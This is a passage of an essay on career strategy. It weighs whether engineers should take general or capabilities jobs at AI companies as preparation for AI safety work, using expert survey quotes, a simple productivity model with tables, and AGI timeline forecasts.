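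A third commenter worried about the advice to concentrate on learning, having seen students who were extremely good at absorbing material get completely lost when they had to find a new problem themselves. Critch did want people to learn by doing research, but the objection is important for anyone who takes a general job to prepare for safety work. Years of carrying out other people's plans may make someone a much better engineer without making them better at choosing what to study.

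### What might stop someone from switching?

Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey warns people not to underestimate value drift. The expert imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriends AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. This person eventually agrees that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. The expert recommends keeping friends who worry about AI risk and continuing to read new work on it. Knowing nothing else about a person, the expert would favour a capabilities role for learning if the person took these precautions and oppose it otherwise.

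Value drift can be hard to tell from learning, because an engineer who works with these systems every day might become less worried for good reasons. Before she starts, she could write down what evidence would change her mind. If she later changes it for some other reason, she could test her reasoning by explaining it to a friend outside the company who is still worried.

Expert 1 is more positive about jobs at AI companies for people early in their careers, because what they learn probably does more good than their junior work does harm. Expert 1 suggests asking whether the company's safety team has an opening, or whether the job could include some safety projects. But Expert 1 also describes people who are comfortable in a capabilities role, keep getting promoted and never get round to the most important safety work, and so would be most excited about an alignment researcher who spent some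 time inside these companies and some time outside.

Money can also make it hard to leave for safety work. Expert 10 advises people to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it too hard to move to a job more focused on doing good, and to keep asking themselves whether they still could. Many engineers needn't take a large pay cut. According to 80,000 Hours, even small safety organisations and non-profits pay competitive salaries, though universities pay less. Moving is harder for someone with valuable shares in a frontier company, or a mortgage that only her present salary will cover. Engineers can reduce the risk of getting stuck by living from the start on what a safety job would pay.

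In discussion with Christiano, Wiblin raised a simpler problem, which is that people tend to get stuck in what they are doing and convince themselves that it is useful. They may never find a good moment to leave, even if their values haven't changed and they haven't got used to a high salary.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people who take a general job as preparation later switch to safety. The estimate that about 80% of former safety fellows work in the field doesn't measure this, because those people had already left other work to train in safety. Interviews with professionals changing careers leave out everyone who meant to change but didn't. To find out, someone would have to ask a few hundred people about their plans as they started general jobs, then contact them again five years later.

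### How much better must preparation make you?

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the chance of switching matters. Suppose an engineer has a safety offer but is considering a general job for two years first. She has T useful years left, including those two. Afterwards there is a probability p that she switches, and she is then k times as productive in safety as she would have been if she had gone straight into it. The general job has no net effect. Counting a year of safety work without the preparation as one unit:

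go straight into safety = T

prepare first = p × k × (T − 2)

Preparing first is better if k is greater than T/(p × (T − 2)), where T is the number of years she has left. If p is 0.7, k must be more than about 2.9 when she has 4 years left, and more than about 1.6 when she has 20.

These figures fall to 2.0 and 1.1 if she is certain to switch, and rise to 4.0 and 2.2 if there is only a 50% chance. With a 70% chance of switching, k must be above 1.4 however many years she has, because there is a 30% chance that she never uses what she learned. She would also learn a lot in two years of safety work, so k measures only the extra benefit of learning elsewhere first. A k of nearly three is plausible for someone who would otherwise struggle in the safety job, but not for someone who can already do it well.

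Preparation can also be much shorter. Ziegler practised for six weeks. Someone with 4 years left who did the same, and was certain to start a safety job afterwards, would need to become only 3% more productive to make up for the delay.

The next table uses the harms from the earlier model, which are 0.11 units per year of pure capabilities work and 0.8 per year of bottleneck work. It assumes a 70% chance of switching, and that people who don't switch keep doing the same harm each year for the rest of their useful years.

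| Safety offer now? | Preparatory job | k needed, 4 years left | k needed, 10 years left | k needed, 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No net effect | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Yes | Pure capabilities | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Yes | Bottleneck work | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| No | No net effect | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| No | Pure capabilities | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No | Bottleneck work | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

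Whether she has a safety offer matters much more than whether the general job does a little harm. If her only alternative is to do nothing useful, a harmless job is worth taking as long as it gives her any chance of doing safety work later. Even a typical capabilities job needs to make her only a fifth as productive as an ordinary safety researcher to be worth taking. But with 4 years left, bottleneck work would have to make her 1.5 times as productive as an ordinary safety researcher just to make up for its harm.

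But she may have another way in, even without an offer today. Suppose she could study full time for a year and then have a 50% chance of a safety job, at ordinary productivity. With 4 years left, this is worth 1.5 units on average, so a harmless general job is better only if k is above about 1.1. With 20 years left, that threshold falls to about 0.75. The comparison leaves out money, which may decide the matter for someone who can't afford a year without pay.

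The numbers don't cover every reason to turn a job down. In a comment on Christiano's interview, Bensinger suggested that people should give some weight to the thought "I at least won't destroy the world by my own hands", because that is the least they would want from everyone else. He meant it as one consideration among many, not as advice to refuse every general job. It is a much stronger reason to refuse bottleneck work than to refuse work on speech recognition.

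### How many useful years are left?

Nobody knows how soon AI will transform society, and forecasts can be hard to compare because they are about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May that there was about a 60% chance that AI systems would develop their own successors without human involvement by the end of 2028. An engineer who started two years of preparation in late 2026 would finish around then.

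In an interview recorded that month, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Clark's forecast is about AI systems automating AI research, while Todd's scenarios are about AI outperforming people at most tasks. AI could reach that level soon after it automates AI research if the automation greatly speeds up progress, as Todd thinks it might, or much later if it doesn't.

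80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* uses evidence up to the end of 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks computing power and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2028–32, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. People may still be able to do useful safety work in either case. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives, so it recommends planning for the next 4 to 15 years, while being prepared for AGI to take much longer.

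Someone who takes both possibilities seriously shouldn't simply plan for the number of years in between. Suppose she thinks 4 and 20 useful years are equally likely. Going straight into safety gives her 12 units on average. Preparing first, with a 70% chance of switching, gives her 7 × k, so it is better only if k is above about 1.7. This threshold is much closer to the one for 20 years than to the one for 4, because she has more work to gain or lose if she has 20 years. If she thinks each year of safety work would be worth five times as much in the short case, the threshold rises to about 2.0.

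Every year within each case also counts equally in these figures. 80,000 Hours expects the most important moments to come when people first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. If so, the two years she spends preparing may matter less than the years that follow, which strengthens the case for preparing, as long as she finishes before those systems are deployed.

80,000 Hours thinks that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. By the formula, this is true if she is certain to switch and has more than about 4.3 years left. But with a 70% chance of switching, a 30% improvement is never enough, because 0.7 × 1.3 is less than one. Even with 15 years left, the chance would have to be at least 82%. The risk that she never switches may not be a problem for some of the preparation 80,000 Hours has in mind, such as finishing a degree, because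 a degree ends on a fixed date, while a permanent job ends only when she decides to leave.

80,000 Hours' advice has moved towards acting sooner. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asks readers to consider plans that pay off earlier. The undated guide to AGI suggests that people under 24 should usually put more weight on building career capital, and people over 30 on using the skills they have. People starting their careers who can't get an entry-level job or fellowship might spend one to three years building skills. In May 2026, Todd said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a recent graduate and a senior government official have very different opportunities for impact.

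PhDs are a partial exception. 80,000 Hours says that whether to do one shouldn't depend much on how soon AGI might arrive, because personal fit matters more than a delay. A PhD student can also do useful safety research during the degree, and can leave fairly easily if time turns out to be shorter than expected. An engineer at a speech recognition company can leave easily too, but she will probably have done less for safety by then.

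For people with some work experience, 80,000 Hours recommends spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then applying for jobs. Even 200 hours is only five weeks of full-time work, so the engineer could do this before accepting a general job. If the safety teams turn her down, she can ask them how to become a stronger candidate over the next 3 to 12 months. Some may tell her to reproduce a few papers, which she could do in her spare time. If they tell her that she needs experience running large experiments, she will know which general jobs to look for, and can agree with a friend on a date when she will apply again.
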